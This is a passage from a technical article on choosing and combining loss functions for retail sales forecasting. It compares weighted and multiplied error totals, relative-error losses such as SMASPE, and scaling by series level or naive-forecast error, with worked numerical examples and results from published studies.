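Birr and colleagues prefer the Tweedie model because the revenue it predicted was close to the revenue achieved, whereas the squared-error model overstated revenue by 21 per cent. An optimiser tends to pick discounts for which the forecast happens to be too high, and this probably does more damage when the forecasts are noisier. But the achieved results favour neither loss clearly. The Tweedie model brought in more revenue, the squared-error model brought in more immediate profit, and long-term profit, which the optimiser was maximising, was practically the same for both. The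 comparison also covers only one simulated week. In Zalando's later tests on real customers, the new system raised profit by about 6 per cent, but the tests compared the whole system with the old one, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

A loss that works well for the mean can still misjudge the range of possible sales. Damato and colleagues forecast about 40,000 series with many zeros, using Gaussian processes, flexible models that predict a whole distribution. They trained one version with the full Tweedie likelihood and another with the likelihood that the usual Tweedie loss implies. The second likelihood fixes φ at 1 and drops a factor that depends on y. Dropping that factor shortens the upper tail.

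They judged both by quantile loss, scaled to make series of different sizes comparable. At the median, the usual loss was at most about 3 per cent worse on any of the five data sets. At the 99th percentile, it was 18 per cent worse on the M5 data (1.37 against 1.16) and 14 per cent worse on data from an online retailer (3.39 against 2.98), with little or no difference for car parts. A retailer who needs only expected sales can therefore use the usual loss with little reduction in accuracy, but one who sets safety stock from the 99th percentile should use the full likelihood or fit that quantile directly.

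### Noise is not importance

Inverse-variance weights don't reflect what an error costs. Iyer and Dabbeeru found that 11 to 21 per cent of the items in each category they studied at the US grocery chain Dominick's made up 80 per cent of unit sales. If a model is off by the same percentage on every item, those best sellers account for 80 per cent of the Poisson deviance but only 11 to 21 per cent of the gamma deviance. A manager whose revenue depends on them may see no reason to give them the smaller share of the loss just because their sales fluctuate by many units.

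If the model is right, however, giving the best sellers less weight improves their forecasts too. Suppose all four items have a true growth factor of 1, and their sales scatter by 20 per cent. Least squares relies almost entirely on the largest item, so its estimate has a standard error of 19.8 per cent. With k = 2, all four items contribute equally and the standard error falls to 10 per cent. The typical error in the largest item's expected sales drops from 1,980 units to 1,000, although its weight has fallen from 99 to 25 per cent.

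The benefit depends on choosing roughly the right power. The next table shows the standard error of b as a multiple of its value with the best weights, again for the four items and a correct model.

| True k | Weights for k = 0 | Weights for k = 1 | Weights for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 253 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Giving small items too much weight does far more harm here than giving them too little, because a few units of chance variation in the smallest item can then greatly change the forecast for the largest. Weights for k = 1 are a sensible default when k is uncertain, since the standard error they produce is never more than 1.8 times the best one. With hundreds of items of each size, the ratios would be the same but the standard errors would be much smaller.

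If the model for the mean is right, a wrong k only makes the estimates less precise. In *Why Transform Y?*, Mullahy and Norton found that Poisson regression and least squares in the original units both gave correct effects on the outcome in a wide variety of simulations. In the simulations of Manning and colleagues, the gamma fit gave correct slopes on average even when the noise was lognormal and its scatter changed with the predictor. But when the log noise had heavy tails, the gamma fit's standard error was two to four times that of least squares on logs. Gelman (2006) usually prefers logs for positive data, but when neither logs nor constant variance fits, he suggests a power law for the variance, with the power estimated from the data.

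If the model is wrong, precision matters less, because the choice of k affects the estimate no matter how much data there is. The largest of the four items sold 8,000 units, but k = 2 forecasts 13,250 and k = 1 forecasts 8,254. A company planning warehouse space should prefer k = 1, even if the items' percentage scatter is constant. When a model has a free scale factor, the Poisson deviance also makes total forecasts equal total sales in the training data, however badly the model fits individual items, while the gamma deviance makes the average of y/f equal 1.

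Fitting the same model with two values of k is a useful check. A correct model should give estimates that differ only by sampling error. If they differ by more, the model is missing something related to size, and improving the model may help more than improving k. Accuracy scores are less useful here because they also depend on k. When Fissler and colleagues scored models on insurance data, a Poisson regression compared well with the other models at powers near 1 and worse as the power rose.

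Fissler and colleagues advise judging models by the cost of their errors when that cost is known. Their example is a windmill owner who sells electricity in advance and pays for any surplus or shortfall. Importance can also be included in the fitting by giving each deviance a weight, and the target is still the mean if the weights are fixed beforehand. For the four items, weighting the gamma deviance by last year's sales gives b = 0.825, exactly the Poisson result, so whether the weights represent noise or importance can't be determined from the fit alone. The standard errors, however, depend on which of the two the weights represent. Software normally assumes that they describe the noise, so an analyst who has added importance weights should ask for robust standard errors, which don't rely on that assumption.

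## Combining totals: weighted sums, normalised sums and products

An analyst who wants a fit that is reasonable in both units and percentages can also calculate two error totals and combine them. Let S be the total squared error, Σ (y − f)², and R the total squared relative error, Σ ((y − f) / y)². For the four items, S is lowest at b = 0.802 and R at b = 1.049. Between these values, any change in b that reduces one total increases the other.

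Engineers call this multi-objective optimisation. *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering* (Marler and Arora, 2004) defines a solution as Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. These solutions form a trade-off curve, which for the four items contains every b from 0.802 to 1.049. Combining the two totals into one number is a way to pick a point on this curve.

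### A weighted sum needs a weight in squared units

The most common combination is the weighted sum, S + λR. The weight λ determines how much squared error the analyst would accept in return for a lower relative error. For f = bx, the solution is

b = (Σxy + λ Σ(x/y)) / (Σx² + λ Σ(x/y)²)

| λ | b | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.802 | 44,600 | 0.614 |
| 1 million | 0.810 | 50,600 | 0.602 |
| 10 million | 0.862 | 411,000 | 0.529 |
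| 100 million | 0.991 | 3.63 million | 0.427 |
| 1 billion | 1.042 | 5.84 million | 0.416 |

Adding the two totals (λ = 1) gives the least squares answer, because S is in the tens of thousands and R is below 1. S is in squared units and R has no unit, so λ must also be in squared units, and the effect of a given value depends on the unit in which the retailer records sales. If the retailer records sales in boxes of ten, S falls by a factor of 100 and R stays the same. A λ of 1 million then gives b = 0.991 instead of 0.810.

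Each weight gives one point on the trade-off curve. According to lecture slides from Stanford, varying the weight from zero to infinity traces the whole curve for two least squares objectives. UCLA's *Multi-objective least squares* plots an example in which the weights 0.1, 1 and 10 give three clearly separate points. Marler and Arora warn that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced solutions. In the table, for example, raising the weight from zero to one million changes b by only 0.008. Marler and Arora also point out that a weighted sum can't reach any non-convex part of a trade-off curve, although such curves are relatively uncommon.

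The weight is easier to choose if the analyst looks at a single observation. With r for the error relative to the actual, an observation adds

(y − f)² + λr² = r² (y² + λ)

to the loss, so g(y) = y² + λ. For items that sell far more than √λ units, this is practically squared error, and for items that sell far fewer, it is practically squared percentage error. With λ = 1 million, the changeover is at 1,000 units. A sales manager may be able to say below what sales level a miss should count as a percentage, and squaring that number gives λ.

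The weighted sum still divides by actual sales, so it leads to low forecasts. For the product with lognormal sales (median 100, σ = 1), a changeover at 100 units gives an optimal point forecast of 39, while mean sales are 165. As before, dividing by last year's sales instead would avoid this.

### Dividing each total before adding

Another way to deal with the units is to divide each total by a typical value of its own before adding. Marler and Arora describe dividing by the total's minimum, or by the largest value it takes at any of the separate optima, which for S is its value at b = 1.049. They also describe subtracting the minimum first, then dividing by the difference between that largest value and the minimum. Machine-learning researchers who train one network for several tasks sometimes divide each loss by its value at the start of training, which is one of the options in *LDC-MTL*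 (2025).

None of these sums depends on the unit of measurement, but for the four items they give very different results:

| Divisor | b | Changeover from percentages to units |
|---|---|---|
| Own minimum | 0.803 | 330 units |
| Starting value, if the search starts at b = 1 | 0.860 | 3,070 units |
| Largest value | 0.863 | 3,180 units |
| Distance from minimum to largest value | 0.926 | 5,570 units |
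| Starting value, if the search starts at b = 2 | 0.946 | 6,570 units |

Normalising replaces the choice of λ with the choice of a divisor, which has the same effect. Dividing each total by its minimum gives squared error more weight because its minimum is so small. One growth factor can fit the dominant item almost exactly, which brings S down to 44,600, less than 1 per cent of its value at b = 1.049. R can't fall below 0.416, about two thirds of its largest value, because no single b fits four such different growth factors. After the division, a small move away from b = 0.802 therefore raises the combined total sharply.

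Marler and Arora call the third method the most robust. For a model with one parameter and two squared-error totals, it always gives the midpoint between the two separate optima. The midpoint is at least a recognisable compromise, although the business may have no particular reason to want it. Normalising by starting values is harder to defend, because a different first guess changes the answer.

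### Multiplying totals

The product S × R needs neither a weight nor a divisor. The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so minimising the product is the same as minimising

log S + log R

Changing the unit of sales multiplies S by a constant, which adds a constant to log S and leaves the best b where it was. At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero. With S′ and R′ for the slopes of the two totals,

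S′ / S + R′ / R = 0

In the equation S′/S + R′/R = 0, each criterion's gradient is divided by its current value, so a 1 per cent reduction in S offsets a 1 per cent increase in R, however large either total is. Multiplying the equation by S gives S′ + (S/R) R′ = 0. This is the condition for a weighted sum with λ = S/R, except that the fit determines λ.

Marler and Arora trace the idea of multiplying objectives together to a 1922 book by Bridgman, who called it a product of powers because each factor may have its own exponent. Marler and Arora suggest it for objectives of different orders of magnitude. In 1978, Gerasimov and Repko used it to design a truss, minimising its weight, its displacement and the difficulty of building it. Few others had used it by 2004, possibly because products are harder to minimise. The meaning of the exponents also remained unclear.

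The method later became popular in machine learning. In *MultiNet++*, Chennupati, Sistu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to interpret road scenes by minimising the geometric mean of the task losses, which is equivalent to minimising their product. In one experiment on synthetic street scenes, a network had to label the objects in an image and estimate their distance. Replacing equal weights with the geometric mean raised the labelling score from 63.5 to 86.9 per cent and the distance score from 71.8 to 73.6 per cent. *Improvable Gap Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) uses a weighted sum of log losses and credits the unweighted version to a 2022 paper by Navon and others. *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) explains that the method is attractive because logarithms bring all losses to the same scale without anyone having to know the original scales.

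Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, consider methods that apply the same increasing function to every loss before comparing them. They prove that if rescaling a loss must never change the solution, this function has to be a logarithm, apart from constants that make no difference. Dividing by the minimum also removes the units, but this doesn't contradict the result, because the divisor changes with the data.

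These results are less encouraging for S and R than they look. A network that labels objects better may also estimate distances better, so both losses can fall together. But S and R measure the same four residuals, and between 0.802 and 1.049 lowering one raises the other.

### Why the product almost ignores percentages

For the four items, the product of totals is lowest at b = 0.803, practically the least squares answer.

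| b | S | R | S × R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.803 | 44,700 | 0.614 | 27,400 |
| 0.926 | 1.59 million | 0.465 | 738,000 |
| 1.049 | 6.21 million | 0.416 | 2.58 million |

Only proportional changes in S and R affect the product, and S can fall by a much larger proportion than R. Multiplying total absolute error by MAPE has the same problem and gives b = 0.800.

The pointwise product gives 0.819, which is also close to least squares, but for a different reason. Its weights, 1/y, depend on the sales figures, not on how well the model fits. If the model fits the largest item almost perfectly, only that item's term becomes small. In the product of totals, the same fit makes S small, and S also multiplies the percentage errors of all the other items.

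If one factor in a product reaches zero, the other no longer matters. S and R reach zero only when every forecast is exactly right, but some other measures can reach zero while individual forecasts are wrong. Suppose a retailer multiplies the error in total sales, |Σy − Σf|, by the MAPE. At b = 0.825 the total forecast is exactly right, so the product is zero however large the MAPE is. Similarly, if the retailer multiplied the squared error for large items by the squared error for small ones, b = 0.8 would fit the only large item exactly and make the product zero, however bad the other forecasts were.

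Minimising S × R^k and raising k to give percentages more influence doesn't solve the problem. With k = 12, b is still only 0.810, but with k = 13 it jumps to 0.999. No exponent gives a value between about 0.81 and 0.99, although the weighted sum can reach all of them. After taking logarithms, this part of the trade-off curve is not convex, which is the case Marler and Arora warn about.

A product can also have several local minima. *Transforms for Multiplicative and Fractional Programming with Broad Applications in Edge Computing* (2023) notes that the product of two convex functions is not always convex. Suppose sales of 100 small items rise from 10 to 20 units each and sales of one large item fall from 10,000 to 8,000. S × R is lowest near b = 0.80, but it has a second local minimum at b = 1.85, where its value is almost 500 times as high. A program that starts at b = 2 and only moves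 downhill would stop at this second minimum and forecast 18,500 units for the large item.

Chen, Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a test with two losses whose trade-off curve they knew. They multiplied one loss by ten, then the other. An equally weighted sum favoured whichever loss was larger. The scaling did not affect the geometric mean, but it got stuck at solutions off the curve, where both losses could still have been reduced.

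Their own method measures, for any solution, how much another solution could reduce the logarithms of all the losses at once, and then minimises this possible improvement. The improvement is zero when no other solution lowers every loss. This helps a complicated model reach the trade-off curve. For the four items, however, the possible improvement is zero for every b from 0.802 to 1.049, so the method would not settle the choice between units and percentages.

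### The sum of normalised errors

Chemists who fit adsorption isotherms often calculate half a dozen error functions and need a way to choose between the resulting curves. *The Statistical Error Optimization of Dye Sorption Equilibria for the Precise Prediction* (2023) credits the usual procedure, the sum of normalised errors, to the 1999 paper by Porter, McKay and Choy. It has five steps:

1. Fit the isotherm once under each error function, which gives one set of parameters per function.
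2. Calculate all the error functions for every one of these fits.
3. Divide each error by the largest value that the same error function takes for any of the fits.
4. Add up the normalised errors of each fit.
5. Choose the fit with the smallest sum.

The next table applies this to the four items with three error functions, including HYBRID, which is the pointwise product apart from a constant.

| Fitted by | b | Squared error | HYBRID | Squared relative error | Sum |
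|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.802 | 0.007 | 0.099 | 1.000 | 1.106 |
| HYBRID | 0.819 | 0.012 | 0.094 | 0.958 | 1.064 |
| Squared relative error | 1.049 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.677 | 2.677 |

HYBRID has the lowest sum of the three by a narrow margin. But the procedure only selects among existing fits and doesn't minimise the sum itself. Setting b = 0.843 would give a lower sum, 1.041, which the procedure can't find because none of the error functions has its minimum there.

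Serafin and Dziejarski used the procedure in their study of carbon dioxide on activated carbon. They compared seven error functions: squared error, absolute error, average relative error, a squared relative error known as Marquardt's percent standard deviation, HYBRID, chi-square and the coefficient of determination (R²). Eight isotherms, four carbons and two temperatures gave 64 cases. HYBRID had the lowest sum in 41 and chi-square in 19, and they recommend both.

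The HYBRID and chi-square results are the same result, because the study's chi-square is HYBRID without its constant factor. Their sums differed by about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴, presumably because the solver stopped at slightly different points. The compromise between absolute and relative error therefore came out best in 60 of the 64 cases, but every sum counted it twice, which gave it an advantage.

Another problem is that the researchers added R² as if it were an error, although a higher R² means a better fit. This hardly matters for most isotherms, because R² is close to 1 for all the fits. For the Temkin isotherm at 0 °C, however, R² ranges from 0.27 to 0.88, and the worst R² values lower the sums most.

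HYBRID would still have won at least some of these cases without the two flaws. For the Langmuir isotherm at 0 °C, leaving out R² and the duplicate gives HYBRID a sum of 2.78, compared with 3.57 for the next best fit. HYBRID also keeps its lead for the Temkin isotherm when 1 − R² replaces R². If the list contains both absolute and relative errors, a compromise tends to do well in this procedure because it is rarely the worst on any measure. Adding three more relative errors to the list would shift the result towards relative fits.

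The dye study, which used five error functions and a graphene adsorbent, had a slightly different result. Squared error had the lowest sum for the Langmuir isotherm, HYBRID had the lowest for the Freundlich isotherm, and the two mostly tied for three others.

The sums also can't show which isotherm fits best, because each isotherm's errors are divided by its own worst values. In the carbon dioxide study, the Temkin isotherm has the lowest sum for the most absorbent carbon, 1.94, although it fits the data very badly. The Radke–Prausnitz isotherm fits the same data almost perfectly and has a sum of 3.56.

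### Relative errors from both ends of the range

Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios (2025), in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, add two bounded relative errors at each observation. They begin with an artificial signal that mostly varies between 1 and 2 but has occasional peaks of up to 11. One estimate follows the whole signal with random errors of about 15 per cent. The other matches the peaks exactly and is constant elsewhere.

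| Estimate | Mean squared error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Follows everything, with noise | 0.215 | 11.3% |
| Exact at the peaks, otherwise constant | 0.107 | 19.9% |

The second estimate has the lower squared error, although it misses all the movement at the low end. The first has the lower MAPE, although its errors at the peaks are large in absolute terms. The researchers wanted a loss that would give weight to errors at both ends of the range.

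The mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE), which Sungil Kim and Heeyoung Kim proposed in 2016 for products with irregular demand, replaces each percentage error |r| with arctan |r|. This is the angle opposite the absolute error in a right-angled triangle whose short sides are the absolute error and the actual value. The angle can't exceed π/2, about 1.57, so a tiny actual value no longer produces an enormous error. But if nothing sells, the error is π/2 for every positive forecast, a weakness MAAPE shares with sMAPE.

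MAAPE has a sharp corner where the forecast is exactly right, which makes it awkward for gradient-based optimisers. Vanegas Arias and colleagues smooth it by using arctan(r²) instead, a loss they call MASPE. They argue that whatever minimises MASPE also minimises MAAPE because the arctangent always increases, but this is true only for one observation, not for an average over several. For the four items, MAAPE is minimised at b = 1.00 and MASPE at about b = 1.05.

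Their final loss, SMASPE, measures each miss against the distance from the bottom of the range and again against the distance from the top:

arctan(((y − f) / (y − low))²) + arctan(((y − f) / (high − y))²)

The analyst chooses the bounds, low and high. With bounds of 0 and 10,000, a one-unit miss adds 0.01 for an item that sells 10 and the same for an item that sells 9,990, but only 0.00000008 for an item that sells 5,000. A 1 per cent miss on the item that sells 9,990 adds 1.56, almost the maximum. Few retailers would want to require so much more precision for their best seller than for a medium seller.

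The researchers therefore also tested looser bounds, extending the range by 10 per cent at each end. They warn that loosening the bounds too far loses the advantage of relative errors. When sales span several orders of magnitude, 10 per cent is already too far. The bounds in the example become −1,000 and 11,000, and a miss on the item that sells 10 is divided by 1,010 instead of 10. For the four items, SMASPE with loose bounds gives b = 0.800, so the largest item dominates the fit even more than with least squares.

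In their tests this didn't matter, because they fitted each product separately and set the bounds from its own sales. They used 6,000 series of weekly sales from five shops, fitted the models to 95 weeks and forecast the next eight. The models were ARIMA, which predicts sales from past values and past errors and had ten parameters, and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, which had three. The table shows the mean absolute error of the forecasts.

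| Loss used for fitting | ARIMA | Holt-Winters |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 43 million | 231 |
| MAAPE | 319 million | 81,200 |
| MASPE | 4,660 | 8,780 |
| SMASPE, tight bounds | 309 | 179,000 |
| SMASPE, loose bounds | 208 | 232 |

Errors in the millions mean that some fits were unstable and their forecasts became extremely large. A few such series can determine the average, and for Holt-Winters the typical errors were similar for all the losses. Tight bounds often led to unstable fits, probably in part because they coincide with each product's lowest and highest sales. For those weeks one denominator is zero, so that part of the loss is π/2 for every forecast except an exact one, and it gives the program no direction in which to improve.

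SMASPE with loose bounds was the only loss that worked with both models. With ARIMA, it also gave the lowest error overall, 10 per cent below the best Holt-Winters result. With Holt-Winters, squared error was also stable, and the two losses gave nearly the same mean absolute error. SMASPE had a slightly higher mean squared error (253,000 against 235,000) but was more accurate in relative terms, with a MAAPE of 0.56 against 0.61. The large difference for ARIMA therefore comes more from numerical stability than from the balance between small and large values.

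The second test was to forecast the output of a solar power plant for the next 72 hours with a small neural network. The data covered 821 days. The researchers divided each day's output by a typical recent peak, so that it ranged from 0 to about 1.

| Loss used for training | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| MAAPE | 0.185 | 0.132 |
| MASPE | 0.123 | 0.121 |
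| SMASPE, tight bounds | 0.109 | 0.098 |
| SMASPE, loose bounds | 0.107 | 0.093 |

SMASPE with loose bounds reduced the mean absolute error by 42 per cent compared with MAAPE and by 40 per cent compared with squared error. The network trained on MAAPE missed the midday peaks, which the SMASPE network captured much better. Surprisingly, the network trained on squared error had the highest squared error of all on the new days. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which the network learned accidental details of its training data. Part of SMASPE's lead may therefore come from easier training. Solar output also suits SMASPE unusually well, because it has a natural floor and a fairly predictable ceiling. A retailer would have to guess the maximum sales of a new product, and that guess would determine which sales levels the model fits most closely.

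## Dividing each series by its own level

A forecaster can also keep an ordinary loss and change the scale of the data. The simplest way is to divide each product's sales and forecasts by its own level, such as its average weekly sales over the past year. If one product usually sells 10 and now sells 12, and another usually sells 10,000 and now sells 12,000, both sales figures become 1.2. If the forecast for each product was its usual level, the error is then 0.2 for both.

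Dividing each series by its level ℓ makes the squared error ((y − f) / ℓ)². Unlike the divisor in squared percentage error, ℓ comes from past sales, so one bad week doesn't make it tiny and a week without sales doesn't cause division by zero. As with any weight fixed in advance, the optimal point forecast is still the mean. For the four items, dividing by last year's sales gives b = 1.325. Absolute error on the same rescaled data is minimized equally by every b from 1.0 to 1.5.

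### Dividing by the error of a naive forecast

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed instead dividing a model's errors by the average size of a naive forecast's errors in the data used for fitting. The naive forecast predicts that each period will repeat the one before. The average size of the scaled errors is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). If a product sold 20, 30, 25 and 35 units, the naive forecast missed by 10, 5 and 10, or 8.3 on average, so a later miss of 5 units counts as 0.6. One of their examples is a lubricant that sells nothing in some months, so its percentage errors are infinite or undefined, but its MASE can still be calculated.

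The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors, dividing the model's mean squared error by the naive forecast's and then taking the square root. The M5 competition used a version called WRMSSE, which weights each series by its share of revenue.

Dividing by the naive error weights products differently from dividing by average sales. If weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution around a steady average, the naive forecast's mean squared error is twice that average. A 10 per cent miss then adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the squared-error loss for a product that sells 10 a week and 10,000/2,000, or 5, for one that sells 1,000. The larger product counts 100 times as much, whereas dividing by average sales would make the two count equally. The naive error measures noise, so dividing squared errors by its square comes close to weighting them by inverse variance. The two divisors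 give the same relative weights only when the percentage scatter is the same for all products.

A naive error can also be zero. The third of the four items sold 1,000 units in both years, so its weight would be infinite if those two years were its only history. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, warn that small naive errors, which can occur in short series, produce outliers in the MASE. They also object to its use of the arithmetic mean. If a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another, the two ratios average 1.25, which makes the naive forecast look better. They recommend the geometric mean, which is 1 in this case.

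In their data, the choice of error measure determines whether manual adjustments appear to improve the forecasts. Experts at a European maker of household products had adjusted 4,779 monthly forecasts. The adjustments raised the MAPE from 48 to 57 per cent but lowered the MASE from 0.96 to 0.90. The adjustments reduced errors by 10 per cent when measured by the geometric mean of the error ratios.

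As a fitting loss, however, the geometric mean multiplies the series' error totals together, so it is zero whenever any series is fitted exactly. Each of the four growth factors fits one of the four items exactly, so the loss is zero at all four. The geometric mean is better suited to comparing methods on series with several forecasts each.

### Peaks and growth within one series

Dividing a whole series by one number makes it comparable with other series but leaves the proportions within it unchanged. Suppose a product sells 80 units in each of 50 ordinary weeks and 600 in each of two Christmas weeks, an average of 100 per week. If a model's error is the same percentage of sales every week, the two Christmas weeks account for 69 per cent of the squared error, whether or not the series is divided by 100. They account for only 23 per cent of the absolute error, and rescaling doesn't change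 that share either.

For the same reason, rescaling doesn't help with a single product whose sales grow a thousandfold. In the earlier example, sales double every month, from 30 units to about two million in month 17, and average about 231,000. Dividing by that average turns the first month into 0.00013 and the last into 8.5. Every squared residual shrinks by the same factor, so the fitted parameters don't change. The average is also far from the actual sales in almost every month. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) cautions against dividing by the mean when it changes over time, since the measure can then shift dramatically as new data arrive.

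A level that moves with the series works better. If the forecaster divides each month by the average of the three months before it, every month from the fourth onwards becomes 3.43, and all of them count equally. But a stock shortage lowers the divisor for the next three months and gives them too much weight.

### Scaling and sampling in large forecasting models

Forecasting models trained on many series often use a moving level of this kind. They calculate the scale of a stretch of recent history and predict the following periods relative to it. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that scaling a network's inputs alone does not equalise the series, because many training procedures convert the predictions back to the original units before calculating the loss. Absolute error then grows with ℓ and squared error with ℓ², so large series still dominate the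 fit. The programmer can prevent this by scaling the actual values too and calculating the loss in scaled units, which takes about one line of code.

*Chronos-2* (2026), a general-purpose forecasting model, adds a step that also reduces peaks. It standardises each series, then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine (arcsinh), which is almost linear near zero and almost logarithmic for large values. A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.88, ten becomes 3.0 and a hundred becomes 5.3. Because the series is standardised first, the result doesn't depend on the unit of sales, as it would if arcsinh were applied to raw figures. If the loss uses the transformed values, errors on large peaks count roughly as log errors. Converting a predicted mean back to units can then bias it, as with logs.

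Scaling can serve to keep numbers within the limited range a network handles well, rather than to treat all series equally. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes an Amazon model for series whose sales approximately follow a power law, so products become steadily rarer as sales increase and there is no natural place to split them into groups. The model divides each product's past sales by one plus their average and multiplies the predicted mean by the same factor. Adding one keeps the divisor from approaching zero. A product that averages 0.01 sales a week has a scale of 1.01, so dividing by it barely changes the sales figures.

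They calculate the likelihood on actual counts, because their negative binomial distribution needs whole numbers. During training, they sample products in proportion to scale, because uniform sampling would rarely select the few large sellers. The network would then fit these products poorly, although they may behave differently and matter more to the business. In Amazon's data by geographic area, only 0.0007 per cent of series sell over 10,000 units a year, so uniform sampling would select one in about every 140 batches of 1,000 series.

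Giving a series a larger weight in the loss would have the same average effect as sampling it more often, but it can make training unstable, because a heavily weighted series that is sampled only occasionally causes a very large adjustment each time. For the four items, sampling in proportion to last year's sales and using squared error on the scaled data gives an expected loss with its minimum at b = 0.825. Sampling this way undoes the equal treatment that scaling gave the series.

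### What improved Amazon's forecasts

Wolff and colleagues tried to improve forecasts for slow sellers by changing the model instead of the loss. Their SPADE-S model still minimises quantile loss in units. It sends established products with no sales in the past year to a separate, simpler branch. The other series pass through several parallel encoders, which summarise the sales history in different ways. The table shows the change in quantile loss at the 90th percentile relative to their baseline models.

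| Units in the past year | Worldwide listings (about 700 million series) | Products by geographic area (about 100 million) | Products by store (about 3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.1% | +0.2% | +0.3% |
| up to 2 | −5.5% | −0.3% | −1.0% |
| over 2, up to 52 | −2.5% | −3.6% | −0.5% |
| over 52, up to 365 | −1.4% | −12.2% | −2.5% |
| over 365, up to 10,000 | −1.0% | −14.8% | −6.1% |
| over 10,000 | −1.2% | −10.3% | −3.3% |
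| All series | −2.2% | −6.6% | −4.3% |

Forecasts improved most for slow sellers in the worldwide listings and for larger sellers in the other two collections. In the data by geographic area, 90 per cent of series had no recent sales, and training on them alongside the others had lowered the forecasts for active products. Removing them from the main branch raised those forecasts. Median forecasts improved less, by 0.8 to 2.0 per cent overall, and got 1.6 per cent worse for products in the geographic data that sold between 2 and 52 units.

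Testing each change separately on the worldwide listings suggests which ones produced the gains. One of these changes extended sampling by size beyond the largest fifth of series.

| Change to the baseline | Loss at the 90th percentile, all series | Series with no recent sales | Over 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by size almost throughout | +2.4% | +32.6% | +0.2% |
| Forecasting zero for series with no recent sales | −1.3% | −10.4% | 0.0% |
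| Both of these | −1.4% | −6.8% | −0.3% |
| Six encoders in parallel, no separate branch | −1.3% | −3.7% | −1.0% |
| Full SPADE-S | −2.2% | −10.1% | −1.2% |

Sampling by size raised over-forecasting of series with no recent sales by 72 per cent at the 90th percentile. For the largest sellers, it reduced over-forecasting by 4 per cent but increased under-forecasting by 5 per cent, so it did not clearly help the products it was meant to favour. Products in the middle bands improved by less than 1 per cent. When a simple rule set the forecasts for inactive series to zero, sampling by size no longer did harm overall, but it barely improved on the rule alone.

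For the inactive listings, the rule did about as well as the full model at the 90th percentile. It would be a simple first step for a retailer with many dead listings, though it can't predict when a product will start selling again. The parallel encoders produced most of the improvement for the largest sellers. Every version used the same loss, so none of these gains came from changing it. Wolff and colleagues did not test a loss on scaled sales, so their results can't show whether it would have worked better.

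### Relative sales or units

Iyer and Dabbeeru trained a model on sales relative to each item's level. Their October 2026 comparison uses nine data sets from four public sources: Walmart sales from the M5 competition, six categories from Dominick's (each treated as a separate data set), breakfast items from 77 stores (Breakfast at the Frat), and sales from Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador.

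One of their two main models is a neural network that carries a description of each item forward through the planned prices and promotions. By default it minimises the Tweedie deviance with k = 1.5 on relative sales, meaning sales divided by the item's recent average. The other is LightGBM, fitted to units with either the Poisson deviance or the Tweedie deviance with k = 1.1. With k = 1.1 on units, an item that sells 100 times as much as another counts 63 times as much in the loss for the same percentage error, whereas the two count equally on relative sales. For the four items, the relative loss gives b = 1.325 and the loss on units gives b = 0.834.

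Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned both models with the same search procedure, which kept the relative Tweedie loss for the network on six of the nine data sets. LightGBM was clearly more accurate on five of these six for the fast sellers, the items that together make up 80 per cent of units. For the slow sellers, each model was clearly more accurate on three. This pattern would be expected if the relative loss shifts accuracy from fast to slow sellers, but neural networks and decision trees differ in many other ways.

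For M5, Favorita and Dominick's snack crackers, the search replaced the relative Tweedie loss with a negative binomial likelihood on units, which reduced the error in the search periods by about 3 to 4 per cent. Under a negative binomial, large items count almost equally for equal percentage errors, so the change does not go back to favouring large items. The improvement may have come from the new likelihoods' different treatment of zeros. On M5 and Favorita, the chosen version predicts separately whether anything sells.

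### What happens to total sales

The main objection to treating every item equally is that a retailer's stock purchases and revenue are totals across items. The scaled fit overforecasts the largest item by 5,250 units, more than four times the combined sales of the other three.

One response is to scale each series first and then weight it by its value. This lets the forecaster choose each series' importance separately from its scale, but weights proportional to sales can cancel the scaling. If naive errors are proportional to sales and all prices are equal, WRMSSE both divides and multiplies each series' error by its sales. With one forecast per item, this leaves only the total absolute error, which gives b = 0.800 for the four items. A weaker weight, such as the square root of last year's sales, keeps part of the equal treatment and gives b = 0.918 with squared error.

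The other response is to add a penalty for error in the total. The loss used in the next table is the sum of squared scaled errors plus a chosen weight times the squared percentage gap between total forecasts and total sales.

| Fit to the scaled data | b | Smallest item (sold 20) | Largest item (sold 8,000) | Total (sold 9,170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.325 | 13 | 13,250 | 14,721 |
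| Penalty on the total, weight 1 | 1.191 | 12 | 11,909 | 13,231 |
| Penalty on the total, weight 10 | 0.932 | 9 | 9,324 | 10,359 |
| Each item weighted by last year's sales | 0.825 | 8 | 8,254 | 9,170 |

With one growth factor for all items, the penalty can correct the total only by lowering every forecast, including those for small items that were already too low. A model that allows growth to differ with size could correct the large items separately, so the penalty would worsen the small items' forecasts less.

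Iyer and Dabbeeru tested both replies, with little success. Weighting the loss towards high-volume series worsened the first trial run on most data sets, even though their accuracy measure, WRMSSE, gives more weight to series with higher revenue or, on Favorita, more units. Earlier, they had combined weights for revenue and sales peaks and lowered k to 1.1. This left the average error almost unchanged (0.853 against 0.856) and reduced it in only 5 of 12 comparisons. These tests are fairly weak because results varied between runs with different random starting points.

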